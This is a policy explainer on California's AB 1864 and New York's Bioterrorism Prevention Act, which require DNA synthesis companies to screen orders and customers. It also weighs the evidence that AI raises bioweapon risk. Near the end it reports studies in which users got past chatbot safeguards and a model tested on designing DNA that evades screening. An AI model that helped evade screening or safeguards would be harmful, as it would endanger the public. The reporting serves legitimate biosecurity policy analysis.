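# US state bills requiring DNA synthesis companies to screen orders and customers

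## How does DNA synthesis screening work, and what does the 2024 federal Framework ask of sellers?

DNA synthesis screening is a check that a company does before making custom DNA or RNA. The company compares the ordered sequence with those of known dangerous pathogens and toxins, and finds out who is buying it and, if there is cause, why. Large sellers have long done this voluntarily, but for years no US law required it. State legislators tried to change that between 2024 and 2026. California got furthest, and its governor signed AB 1864 on 30 September 2026. The New York Assembly passed a Bioterrorism Prevention Act in March 2026. Both measures are based on the 2024 federal Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, which was never a general law and by then was in some doubt even as a statement of federal policy.

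### Buying DNA to order

DNA and RNA are chains of small units called nucleotides, which biologists write as letters. A researcher who wants a particular gene no longer needs an organism that carries it. They can design the sequence on a computer and send the file to a company, which builds the molecule and ships it. These products are called synthetic nucleic acids, and laboratories use them to develop vaccines and drugs, among many other things.

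In federal documents, "providers" are the companies that make and distribute synthetic DNA. Well-known providers include Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and GenScript, and BGI is a large provider in China. Most buyers are pharmaceutical companies, universities and contract research organizations, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026), which puts the US share of worldwide purchasing at around 30 to 40 percent.

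Some laboratories make their own. A benchtop synthesizer is a machine that a manufacturer sells to a laboratory or institution so that its researchers can produce nucleic acids in-house. (The federal definition turns on the intended use and not the size, so a machine that stands on the floor still counts.)

Screening takes place at the seller because genetic sequence data are openly available, but someone still has to make the physical DNA, and the provider sees both the order and the person placing it. Mehta and Hopkins describe synthesis, the step where a digital sequence becomes physical material, as the key chokepoint for intercepting misuse. However, *Gene Synthesis Security* (2024), a staff paper from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, an advisory body to Congress, acknowledges that no screening system is likely to stop a sophisticated state or non-state actor.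 The staff expected screening to work best against accidental orders and unsophisticated buyers. They also worried about benchtop machines, which let customers synthesize DNA on their own premises.

### One order, from submission to shipment

*Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023), voluntary guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), gives the fullest public description of the process. If a university laboratory orders a stretch of 1,000 nucleotides, for example, the provider should first verify the customer's identity, as with every order.

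Software then compares the order with a database of known sequences, usually by a method called "Best Match". The program takes the order one window at a time, originally 200 nucleotides, and finds the known sequence with the highest percentage of identical letters. It does the same for the proteins that the order could encode. Three nucleotides specify one amino acid, the building block of proteins, so a window of 200 nucleotides corresponds to 66 amino acids. Each of the two DNA strands can be read from three starting points, which gives six possible readings. If the closest match belongs to a regulated pathogen or toxin, and the same stretch does not occur in an unregulated organism, the order contains a sequence of concern. HHS chose this relative test to limit false alarms, because dangerous and harmless organisms share a lot of genetic material.

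If screening finds no match, the order goes into production. If it finds one, the provider reviews the order more closely. A match doesn't imply wrongdoing, since people who work on vaccines or diagnostic tests have good reason to order such material. The provider now checks the customer's legitimacy as well as identity, by finding out what the sequence is for and whether the customer belongs to a real institution that does this kind of work. HHS suggests looking at evidence such as publications, grant numbers, business licenses, or the name of the institution's biosafety officer. A customer who knows an order will be flagged can save time by sending this information in advance.

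If the answers are satisfactory, the provider makes and ships the DNA. If they are not, HHS advises the provider to refuse the order and strongly encourages it to contact the weapons of mass destruction coordinator at the nearest FBI field office. In April 2024, when the Commission's staff described this process, no law required a provider to act on a worrying order.

Human review is the expensive part of screening. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, trace how the price of synthetic DNA kept falling while experts stayed expensive, so screening took up a growing share of the cost of an order. In 2009, two large manufacturers proposed a faster, cheaper system that would drop the human reviewer and check orders against a preselected list. Critics objected that it was less effective than what many firms were already doing,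 and its backers withdrew it within months. Careful screening still costs a company money that a careless competitor saves, which is one reason to doubt that every company would ever screen voluntarily.

### Voluntary rules, 2009 to 2023

Some companies began screening DNA orders voluntarily, before the government acted, soon after scientists at Stony Brook showed in 2002 that they could build a working virus entirely from synthetic material. In November 2009 five of these companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members follow a shared protocol. The current version, from September 2024, covers sequence screening, customer screening, record keeping, refusal and reporting of orders, and compliance with existing regulations. A human expert must review every possible pathogen or toxin match and accept the order, accept it subject to further checks on the customer,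 or reject it. Members keep every sequence screening result for at least eight years, and they do not ship DNA from regulated pathogens to resellers who will not identify the end user.

Companies also had a legal reason to screen. Federal rules on dangerous pathogens and on exports already covered some sequences, and a provider that supplied one to an unauthorized customer could be liable, even though the law did not require screening.

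HHS issued its first screening guidance in October 2010. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a 2026 law paper, identifies it as the first from any national government. An interagency group had preferred voluntary guidance to legislation because officials could revise it as the science changed and would not need to build a regulatory system. The 2010 guidance covered only double-stranded DNA, and only stretches of at least 200 nucleotides that matched regulated agents. Commenters had asked HHS to include the short single strands that laboratories order in large numbers. HHS declined, reasoning that it was harder to build an agent from them and that screening would be much harder for their makers.

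By 2023, HHS had revised its guidance to cover RNA as well as DNA, single strands as well as double, and makers of benchtop synthesizers as well as synthesis providers. The guidance was still voluntary. It also recommended that the industry lower its screening threshold to 50 nucleotides within three years. Mehta and Hopkins found that by 2024 the major providers commonly screened their orders, while smaller ones did so inconsistently.

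### The six actions of the 2024 Framework

The push to go further came from AI policy. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence, which included a section on the misuse of synthetic nucleic acids. It directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to write a screening framework, and the agencies that fund life sciences research to make compliance a condition of funding. OSTP published the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) on 29 April 2024 and revised it that September.

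A provider or manufacturer that wants to sell to federally funded researchers has six things to do under the text that OSTP (2024) published:

1. Attest. The company states that it follows the Framework, either on a public website or directly to the customer and the funding agency.
2. Screen orders for sequences of concern.
3. Screen customers. Identity checks apply to every order, and legitimacy checks to anyone ordering a sequence of concern or a benchtop synthesizer.
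4. Report potentially illegitimate orders to the relevant authorities, including, where appropriate, an FBI field office. Suspected export violations go to the Department of Commerce.
5. Keep records for at least three years. These include flagged orders, the exchanges with customers, and the reasons for each decision, even where the company went on to fill the order.
6. Secure its information, which means customers' identities and designs as well as any database of dangerous sequences, since such a database would itself be worth stealing.

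The Framework relied mostly on sellers' own attestations of compliance, which required little detail. Under the September revisions, someone with authority had to sign the attestation and renew it by 1 January each year. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *For Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers*, a compliance guide, adds that a company had to promise to tell its federally funded customers within 72 hours if it stopped complying. Twist Bioscience (2024) signed a statement that September that it "adheres to all requirements" and listed its practices in a few bullet points. CDC, the federal public health agency, drafted a template form and estimated that it would take 20 minutes to complete. Nobody was checking the screening programs themselves. The Biden order had told the Department of Homeland Security to develop stress tests and the National Institute of Standards and Technology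 to develop ways of assessing conformity, but Epstein and colleagues report that neither agency had done so before the order lapsed.

For benchtop machines, the Framework focused on the buyer. Manufacturers had to verify that the purchasing institution was legitimate and would restrict access to legitimate users, and to track any transfers of the machine. If a machine ran only on the manufacturer's own chemicals, the manufacturer also had to vet buyers of those chemicals, including owners who had acquired the machine before the Framework existed.

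### Two definitions and a date

OSTP's first definition of a sequence of concern, in force from the start, covers any sequence whose best match is to an agent on the Biological Select Agents and Toxins List or, for international orders, the Commerce Control List, unless the sequence also occurs in an unregulated organism or toxin. A second definition, due to apply from 13 October 2026, would add sequences "known to contribute to pathogenicity or toxicity", whether or not they came from anything on a list.

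On the same date, the minimum length for screening was to drop from 200 nucleotides to 50. OSTP took the date from the 2023 guidance, which HHS had issued exactly three years before it. The shorter minimum would bring much shorter orders into screening and mean that long orders were compared in smaller segments. Providers were also to start screening each customer's orders together, including those placed at different times, and manufacturers were to build sequence screening into benchtop machines.

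The shorter length is easier to apply than the wider definition because a company can measure it, though shorter stretches produce more false alarms. The wider definition is harder to apply because companies may not have a complete list to screen against. HHS acknowledged in 2023 that a full database of harmful sequences might not yet exist, and the Commission's staff found no general agreement on which sequences belong in one beyond those of certain known pathogens. OSTP seems to have recognized the problem, since it asked providers only to "make efforts" to screen for the additional sequences and let them choose their tools.

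OSTP's September 2024 revisions loosened the Framework slightly by allowing providers to exempt sequences that come from a listed agent but pose no known risk. Epstein and colleagues treat this as a significant break from more than a decade of federal guidance that covered every sequence unique to a regulated agent. The exemption may be narrower than that suggests, because it is optional and the Johns Hopkins guide rules out using it for any sequence from a regulated virus.

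### Who fell outside, and what happened next

OSTP tied the Framework's six actions to federally funded purchases. Researchers with federal life sciences funding could use it to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that had attested to following the Framework. The Framework encouraged wider use but could not require it. A company that sold only to privately funded customers had no obligations under it, and those customers could also buy from companies that had never attested.

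It is hard to say how large a gap this left. Mehta and Hopkins cite an estimate that 75 percent of US life sciences research has federal funding. The estimate measures research rather than DNA orders, but it suggests that few big providers could ignore the condition without losing a lot of business. A 2015 study from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research organization, had made the same argument for using federal grants to influence sellers. This approach puts the least pressure on small sellers with few federally funded customers, and small sellers' screening was already patchy.

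President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, but by then the funding agencies had written the purchasing condition into their own rules. It took effect on 26 April 2025, after a grace period. Only nine days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), which gave OSTP 90 days to "revise or replace" the Framework. The new order still supported screening, calling for enforcement terms that the Framework had lacked and a strategy to reach buyers without federal funding.

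The 90-day deadline passed in early August 2025 without a new framework. The strategy for other buyers, due that November, did not appear either. It was unclear what rules applied in the meantime. Epstein and colleagues write that the May order rescinded the Framework, but the order did not explicitly do so, as the Johns Hopkins guide noted at the time. HHS's preparedness office, ASPR, posted a notice on its *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* page promising an update once the new version was available. Some academic researchers told Epstein and colleagues that they thought even the 2023 guidance had lapsed.

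On 24 June 2026, Senator Jon Ossoff wrote to OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, to ask whether a replacement existed, noting that this was still unclear more than 400 days after the order (Ossoff, 2026). No replacement had appeared by 13 October, when the 50-nucleotide rule was to begin. One came on 5 November 2026, five weeks after California's law. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reported that it too covers only researchers with federal funding.

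## What do the California law and the New York bill require?

California's AB 1864 requires any company that makes synthetic nucleic acids in the state, or sells them to customers there, to follow the 2024 Framework, regardless of who funds the customer. New York's bill would have the state health department write the rules instead. California legislators had been trying to regulate DNA sellers since 2020, well before any federal funding condition existed.

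### Earlier bills, 2020 to 2022

Assemblymember Rudy Salas made the first attempt with AB 1966 in 2020. The bill would have required the California Department of Public Health to write screening guidelines and certify providers and manufacturers operating in the state. According to a BillTrack50 entry, evidently for the same bill, anyone receiving state resources would also have had to buy from certified companies. The Assembly Health Committee postponed its hearing on 17 March 2020, and the bill died in committee.

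Salas's next bill, AB 70, would have let companies choose between joining the IGSC and having the department verify that their own screening was at least as strong as the IGSC's protocol. The final version passed 35–0 in the Senate and 67–0 in the Assembly, according to LegiScan's *CA AB70*, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 5 October 2021.

Newsom's reasons appear in a later staff analysis, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Gene synthesis equipment manufacturers and providers* (2026). AB 70 would have let the department charge companies fees before the program existed and before they had to comply, which he called "not implementable". He wanted legislators to consider funding for a new regulatory program in the annual budget. He also doubted whether a "patchwork of state and federal regulations" was the best way to handle an international problem.

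A third Salas bill, AB 1963, became law in 2022, but it covers only university purchasing and places no duties on sellers. It requires California State University, and requests the University of California, to write guidance on buying from companies that guard against misuse. In Maryland, a 2021 bill, HB 1256, was withdrawn.

AB 1864 avoids Newsom's funding objection because it creates no state program. The patchwork objection is harder to answer. The Legislature used a federal standard instead of writing its own, but the federal government has since switched to a different one.

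### How AB 1864 became law

Assemblymember Marc Berman wrote AB 1864, which the Assembly passed 78–0 on 26 May 2026. The Senate passed an amended version on 19 August, according to the hearing list in CalMatters' *AB 1864* (2026). The Assembly accepted the changes 77–0 the next day, and Governor Newsom signed the bill on 30 September. His office announced it in *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) as part of a package of AI laws, although the bill's text does not mention AI.

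The California law is Chapter 852 of the 2026 statutes. It sets no starting date and has no urgency clause, so under the state's usual rule it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Online summaries of the law can differ from its final text. The summary at the top of GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026), marked as verified on 3 October 2026, lists a maximum penalty of $1,000 a day and a power for the health department to write regulations. Neither provision is in the chaptered text (the final law as filed with the Secretary of State), which appears further down the same page.

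The 18 May version no longer gave the department power to write regulations, but the June Senate Judiciary analysis of that version quotes a letter from the bill's sponsors, two AI policy groups, that still describes this power. The $1,000 maximum stayed in the bill until after the June hearing. The final text also includes an explicit duty to post the attestation on a public website and a delay for the Framework's stricter requirements, neither of which appears in the June analysis.

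### Which companies the law covers

AB 1864 applies to companies that provide synthetic nucleic acids or manufacture benchtop synthesizers, if they make these products in California or sell or deliver them to customers there. A provider that makes DNA in California therefore has to screen orders from other states too. The law requires a provider that makes DNA in Texas to screen an order from California, but not one from Ohio.

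A state that regulates companies elsewhere may face a constitutional challenge. Under the dormant Commerce Clause doctrine, courts can strike down some state laws that burden trade between states, even where Congress has not legislated. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff thought AB 1864 was probably safe. They relied on *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, a 2023 Supreme Court decision, for the principle that a state may generally regulate sales within its borders as long as it does not favor local businesses. AB 1864 treats Californian and outside sellers alike, which supports the staff's view, though courts can still strike down such a law if its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" relative to its local benefits.

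The definitions come from the Framework. A provider synthesizes nucleic acids and distributes them in a transaction, so the term excludes scientists who make DNA for a collaborator and companies that make it only for their own use. A reseller that synthesizes nothing also seems to fall outside the definition, although the company that made the DNA would still have to screen the order. California's university purchasing law uses a wider definition that includes distributors and firms that only modify or purify the product.

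Customers have no duties under AB 1864. The law explicitly exempts several activities when a customer carries them out, including drug research, tests used in clinical studies, gene therapy and the manufacture of biologics. This exemption depends on what the company is doing, so a drug company can buy DNA without coming under the law, but if it also sells DNA, it is a provider for those sales.

AB 1864 binds DNA synthesis companies, so a researcher in California who buys from a company that ignores the law does not violate it. The federal purchasing condition, by contrast, applied to researchers.

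### What a covered company must do

A covered company must carry out the Framework's six actions and attest that it does so. The Framework let companies give this attestation privately to customers and funding agencies, but AB 1864 requires them to post it on a public website, where competitors and state lawyers can see which companies have made it. No state agency checks the attestation beforehand.

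AB 1864 requires companies to comply wherever the Framework uses "should", which would be optional in ordinary guidance. Actions that are only "encouraged" remain optional. This turns guidance into law quickly, but it doesn't make vague guidance precise. A court would have trouble deciding, for example, how much screening satisfies OSTP's request to "make efforts" on sequences from unlisted agents.

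AB 1864 also specifies the September 2024 revision of the Framework, and no later federal revision or replacement changes a company's duties in California unless the Legislature amends the law. This made sense in the summer of 2026, when the White House was a year late with its replacement and companies could not know what would be in it. The drawback is that the standard will become outdated, because neither the November 2026 federal policy nor better screening methods will change it.

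The Framework defines sequences of concern partly by pointing to official lists of dangerous agents, and agencies revise those lists. AB 1864 does not specify whether a company should use the lists as they stood in September 2024 or as they stand on the day of the order.

The Framework's stricter provisions are due on 13 October 2026, but AB 1864 does not require them until 13 October 2027. For most of the law's first year, companies have to screen orders of 200 nucleotides or more, using the narrower definition of a sequence of concern. From 13 October 2027, the 50-nucleotide minimum and the wider definition apply, along with the Framework's later rules on combined orders and benchtop machines.

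A company that violates the law faces a civil penalty of up to $5,000 for each day the violation continues, depending on severity, or at most about $1.8 million over a full year. Only the Attorney General can sue. The law sets up no inspections or licenses and appropriates no money, so the Attorney General's office will have to find violations with its existing resources. It can easily spot a missing attestation, but if a company posts its attestation and then screens badly, the office would probably find out only after a complaint or an incident.

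### An order for 300 nucleotides

If a provider in Massachusetts receives an order for 300 nucleotides from a new customer in San Diego in March 2027, AB 1864 applies because the customer is in California. The provider must already have its attestation on a public website.

A provider must screen any order over 200 nucleotides. If its software finds a sequence of concern, the provider must establish whether the buyer has a legitimate use for it, as well as who the buyer is.

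The buyer may well be a new vaccine company with a proper laboratory, in which case the provider can ship the DNA but must keep a record of the match and the reasons for its decision for at least three years. If the buyer has no convincing explanation, the provider must report the order to the relevant authorities and still keep the record. HHS's guidance also advises the provider to refuse the order. From 13 October 2027, the provider would have to follow the same steps for an order of 100 nucleotides.

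Now suppose the provider had stopped checking its customers altogether and shipped the order. If the Attorney General proved that the provider had gone 30 days without checks, the maximum penalty would be 30 × $5,000, or $150,000. Under the version the Senate Judiciary Committee considered in June, it would have been $30,000. The court could set a much lower penalty for a less serious violation.

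The sum is easy to calculate here because the failure clearly lasted 30 days. It would be harder to calculate for one bad shipment from a company that otherwise screens properly, because the sum depends on the number of days rather than orders, and the law does not define when such a violation ends.

### New York: from 15 requirements to department rules

New York's legislators first proposed a long list of duties, then removed almost all of them. Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the first bill, A10095, on 3 May 2024, four days after OSTP published the Framework. The bill, New York State Assembly's *Bioterrorism prevention act* (2024), relied on the IGSC's protocols rather than the Framework. Companies in the state would have had to follow those protocols and meet 15 minimum requirements.

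To screen sequences, companies would have had to compare every complete order, and all six of its protein readings, with a database of regulated pathogens, and have a human expert review each possible match. To screen customers, they would have had to collect each customer's address, institution, telephone number and email, and check customers against federal sanctions and export lists. They could have supplied genes from regulated pathogens only to researchers at genuine institutions, and would have needed a written description of the intended use for the most sensitive sequences. They would also have had to keep records for eight years, compared with three under the Framework, and report suspicious customers to law enforcement.

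For all this detail, A10095 contained no penalty. It went to the Assembly Health Committee, and LegiScan's *NY A10095* (2024) records no further action.

Bores introduced the same list again in January 2025 as A3283, also under the title *Bioterrorism prevention act* (New York State Assembly, 2025). The New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A3283* (2025) page lists four amended versions, A to D, and includes the text of the first three. Version A, from March 2025, replaced the list with a single sentence requiring companies to follow the latest IGSC protocol. This would have been easy to update, but it would have let an industry body change New York's legal requirements by revising its own document. Version B, from February 2026, instead required companies to follow rules set by the state health department, which would base them on generally accepted industry standards and consider the recommendations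 of the IGSC and similar organizations.

Version C followed on 12 March 2026, and the New York State Assembly passed it on 23 March. This version requires the department's rules to cover identifying potentially dangerous sequences, screening customers and keeping records. It does not mention the 2024 Framework or include a minimum order length, an attestation or a duty to report suspicious orders. The department could presumably add some of these in its rules. The bill also sets no penalty, so enforcement would depend on whatever general penalties New York's public health law already provides.

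Versions B and C of the bill cover makers of equipment "intended for use by a gene synthesis provider", and define a provider as an entity that synthesizes nucleic acids and distributes them. A university laboratory that buys a benchtop synthesizer for its own research does not distribute the nucleic acids it makes. Read literally, the bill might therefore not cover the machines that most concern people who worry about in-house synthesis, even though its title refers to manufacturers of gene synthesis equipment in general.

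| | California AB 1864 | New York A3283, version C |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Signed 30 September 2026 | Passed the Assembly 23 March 2026 |
| Standard | 2024 Framework, September 2024 text | Rules that the health department would write |
| Sellers outside the state | Covered when the customer is in California | Not specified |
| Benchtop synthesizers | Covered | Unclear |
| Attestation | Required, on a public website | None |
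| Reporting suspicious orders | Required | Not mentioned |
| Records | At least three years | Required, period left to the department |
| Penalty | Up to $5,000 a day, sought only by the Attorney General | None in the bill |
| Start | 1 January 2027, with stricter provisions from 13 October 2027 | 90th day after becoming law |

One clear advantage of New York's approach is that a department can usually revise a rule more easily than a legislature can amend a statute. But the department would need staff who understand the subject, and the cost of a new state program was one of the reasons Newsom gave for vetoing AB 70. The New York bill also sets no deadline for the rules, so it could take effect after 90 days and still require nothing of companies until the department issued them.

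### The New York Senate, and other states

Senator Michael Gianaris introduced the companion bill, S9279, in February 2026. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S9279A* (2026) shows that, after an amendment in March, its operative text was the same as version C's. The bill reached the Senate's floor calendar in May. The last action listed in FastDemocracy's *S 9279* (2026) is the bill's second report on 20 May. The next stage is third reading, when senators can vote on it.

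The Legislature adjourned on 5 June. PolicyRisk's *Relates to the operation of gene synthesis providers* ends its timeline for the Assembly bill with the bill's referral to the Senate Health Committee on 23 March, and the "Passed" label at the top of the page refers only to the Assembly. Neither tracker shows whether the Senate voted in the last two weeks of the session, when lawmakers passed hundreds of bills.

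The bill's next step depends on that vote. Because 2026 was the second year of a two-year session, any bill that did not pass both houses has died and must be reintroduced under a new number, according to the *2026 Health/Mental Hygiene End of Session Bill Summary* (2026) from NYSAFP, the state's association of family doctors. A bill that passed both houses must reach Governor Kathy Hochul by the end of the year. If the Bioterrorism Prevention Act has to be reintroduced, it will need a new Senate sponsor, since Gianaris did not run for reelection.

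There is little sign of similar bills in other states, though the evidence is thin. LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S09279* (2026) includes an automated list of similar bills, but the only other one on gene synthesis is California's AB 1864. Most of the rest are about kratom (a herbal drug) or chemicals in hair products.

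## How strong is the argument that AI makes screening more necessary?

Two organizations that work on AI, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, sponsored AB 1864 (in California, a bill's sponsors are the outside organizations behind it). They and their allies told the California Senate Health Committee that advances in AI were increasing the risk of someone misusing gene synthesis to produce a dangerous pathogen or toxin. A technology policy group and a teachers' union added that making a live virus used to take specialized expertise, and that AI might now help novices create biological weapons.

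Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also wrote in support. It argued that the AI advances that will help cure disease are also making dangerous biology easier to design, so developers should build safeguards into their models and pair those safeguards with protections such as screening. No other AI developer appears on the committee's list of supporters. In a statement to the committee, Assemblymember Berman warned about bioweapons but did not mention AI.

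On 4 June 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined scientists, former security officials and DNA company executives in an open letter calling for mandatory screening. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank that helped organize the letter, published it as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology counted 69 signatories in its June newsletter (NSCEB, 2026).

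The signatories' first request was for Congress to pass a law that session, but they wrote that states "should also consider implementing requirements based on existing federal and industry guidelines". That describes AB 1864 fairly well, so Berman and his allies could cite the letter in support of a state bill.

The letter's signatories call the evidence about present-day threats from AI "genuinely mixed" and say that the case for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI. They include Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI Snake Oil*, a book skeptical of many claims about the technology.

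Supporters make two separate claims about AI. The first is that chatbots give beginners help that once only an expert could provide, which leaves the physical material as the main remaining barrier. The second is that AI design tools can produce harmful proteins unlike any known one, which screening software might miss. The evidence for both deserves a close look because AI companies, which also make this argument, have little to lose from a law that puts all its duties on DNA sellers, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

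### Chatbots and the virology test

The legislature's main evidence about chatbots was a finding that o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on questions about troubleshooting laboratory protocols. Staff of both Senate committees cited the finding.

The questions come from the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, developed with the Center for AI Safety. In the format that Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) used in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, each question comes with four to ten statements, and the test-taker has to pick out all the true ones. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except AI models and colleagues, but they averaged only about 22 percent. The 94 percent is o3's rank among the experts, not its score. Because the experts scored so low, a model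 could outrank most of them and still get many questions wrong.

Newer models do much better than the experts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports a score of 58 percent. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), developers found that their model, which anyone can download, was roughly level with the experts. That result may matter more for policy, because a developer cannot block requests to a model that runs on someone else's computer.

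The test measures the quality of advice. It doesn't measure whether a person could follow the advice in a laboratory or obtain the materials. It also doesn't show whether a beginner would know what to ask, because experts wrote the questions in technical language.

Zhang and colleagues gave beginners AI models from 2025 and set them biology problems on a computer. On the virology test, beginners with AI scored 28 percent, slightly better than the experts, while those with only the internet scored 5 percent. Across all the tests, accuracy rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, so it somewhat overstates the change in accuracy. Only ten people took the written tests, however, and no one in the study did any laboratory work.

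### Beginners in a real laboratory

The best evidence on practical work is a randomized trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a Massachusetts laboratory in the summer of 2025. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual filters for dangerous requests. The tasks stood in for the steps of building a virus from a known genetic sequence.

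Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core steps, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The AI group did better at growing cells, with 69 percent succeeding compared with 55 percent, though that difference could have been due to chance. They also tended to get further through each procedure before failing. But the models often gave them wrong sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

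So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 percent of the internet group to succeed. At the rate they observed, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI made success less likely) to 2.62.

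The trial did not require participants to acquire any materials. They had to choose the right ones from an inventory, but the DNA was already in the laboratory. Even so, 144 of the 153 did not complete the core steps, including some who dropped out or missed too many sessions. This counts against the claim that physical material is the main barrier left, because with the models of mid-2025, a lack of practical skill still stopped most people who already had the DNA.

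Those models are now well over a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do, and no comparable trial has tested the models of late 2026.

### What AI companies think their models can do

AI companies' own assessments put the risk higher than the trial would suggest, partly as a precaution. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* safety document says that the company applied its "High" biological risk rating when it launched the agent in 2025, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

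Anthropic separates two levels of danger. At the lower level, a model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known weapon and use it. At the higher level, a model could replace the rare experts whom even a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treats the model Mythos 5.1 as having reached the lower level, though it says it is hard to be fully confident. It concluded that the model had not reached the higher level, because the model produced few new ideas and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. The biology experts who tested the model gave its help a median score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time.

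These are a company's judgments about its own product. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* urges Anthropic to run more tests with human participants and to conduct independent risk assessments. Some outside testing already happens. SecureBio tested an OpenAI model before release and kept control of its methods, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

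Some evidence also comes from actual use. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported biological weapons (Associated Press, in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says It Blocked Misuse of Its AI That Could Have Supported*, 2026). This suggests that some people are trying, but we can't tell from it whether they could have succeeded or would have ordered DNA.

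### Why the chatbot claim supports covering every seller

If chatbots do make beginners more capable, the natural response is to require every seller to screen. A beginner following a chatbot's advice is most likely to want something already known to be dangerous, and existing software is good at recognizing known sequences. In a 2025 comparison that the Health Committee's staff cite, all six screening tools had a sensitivity above 95 percent on a federal test set. The weak point is the seller who doesn't run the software, since a customer turned away by one company can try another.

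There may be many such sellers. The same staff analysis cites a 2025 industry map in which only 69 of more than 700 providers and manufacturers had confirmed that they screen. The others may screen too, and IGSC members say they account for about 80 percent of the world's commercial capacity. The share of orders that go unscreened is therefore probably much smaller than the share of companies that haven't confirmed they screen, but a determined buyer needs only one seller that doesn't.

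This is a good argument for AB 1864's main change, which is to cover sellers regardless of who funds their customers. It is a weaker argument for relying on attestations, because a law that covers every seller without checking their compliance would close only part of the gap. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium, a research organization, placed test orders with providers and found that neither a provider's IGSC membership nor its own statement of compliance ensured that it would turn away illegitimate customers.

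The chatbot claim doesn't have to be fully proved to support a mandate, because the case for screening is older than chatbots. HHS was already recommending screening in 2010. If AI even modestly increases the number of capable beginners, that case gets stronger. But the 94 percent figure does not show that getting the DNA is now the only obstacle to a beginner making a weapon.

### Design tools and unfamiliar proteins

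The claim about design tools concerns how well screening works. Jason Gammack, chief executive of the DNA company Ansa Biotechnologies and a signatory of the open letter, makes two separate arguments, that participation must become mandatory and that the technology must improve. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, he explains that comparing orders with databases of known threats becomes less reliable if AI can redesign a sequence so that it looks different but keeps a dangerous function.

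In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, a Microsoft-led team tested screening software on AI-designed proteins before and after an update. The high scores in the comparison of six tools don't settle whether such software can reliably catch AI-designed proteins, because it can do well on a standard test set and still miss a design unlike anything in it.

Anthropic has tested its chatbots on a related ability, designing DNA that would pass screening and still work. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of ten pathogens, which fell short of even the company's "low concern" threshold. Anthropic plans to retire the test because it thinks a design with a passing score might not work in a laboratory. The result is therefore weak evidence either way.

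Someone who wants to use an unfamiliar design probably needs more skill than someone copying a known agent, because they have to judge whether the design would work and then make it. Mandatory screening would do less to stop such a person. They are closer to the kind of sophisticated actor that staff of the national biotechnology commission thought no screening system was likely to stop.

If the design-tool claim is right, lawmakers need a standard that improves over time. Requiring more companies to run today's software would help, but they would all miss the threats it can't detect. Gammack wants future systems to assess a sequence's predicted function and context as well as its similarity to known threats.

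AB 1864 goes a small way in this direction. Once its wider definition of a sequence of concern takes effect, it will cover sequences beyond the official lists, but only those "known" to contribute to disease or toxicity. A newly designed protein seems unlikely to meet that test before anyone has studied it. Companies can adopt better software under the law's fixed 2024 text, and some surely will, but the law doesn't require them to.

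The bill's sponsors seem to have seen this problem. By the time they wrote to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, legislators had dropped the health department's power to adopt newer federal guidelines. The sponsors argued in their letter that this power would help California "navigate a changing threat landscape". AB 1864 therefore does least to address the part of the AI argument that is most specific to AI.

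### Getting dangerous material another way

One objection is that people can obtain many pathogens without ordering DNA, either from nature or from laboratory stocks, and screening does nothing about those routes. The objection is strongest for agents that are easy to find elsewhere and weakest for those that someone would have to build.

Supporters reply that screening is one of several layers of protection, along with safeguards in AI models. Anthropic's general-release model of November 2026 has strong biology safeguards, and organizations doing biomedical research can apply for a version with fewer restrictions, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). But model safeguards have gaps too. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, about 90 percent of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past them, and developers have little control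 over models that people can download. A check at the DNA company works whichever model a customer used, and even if they used none.

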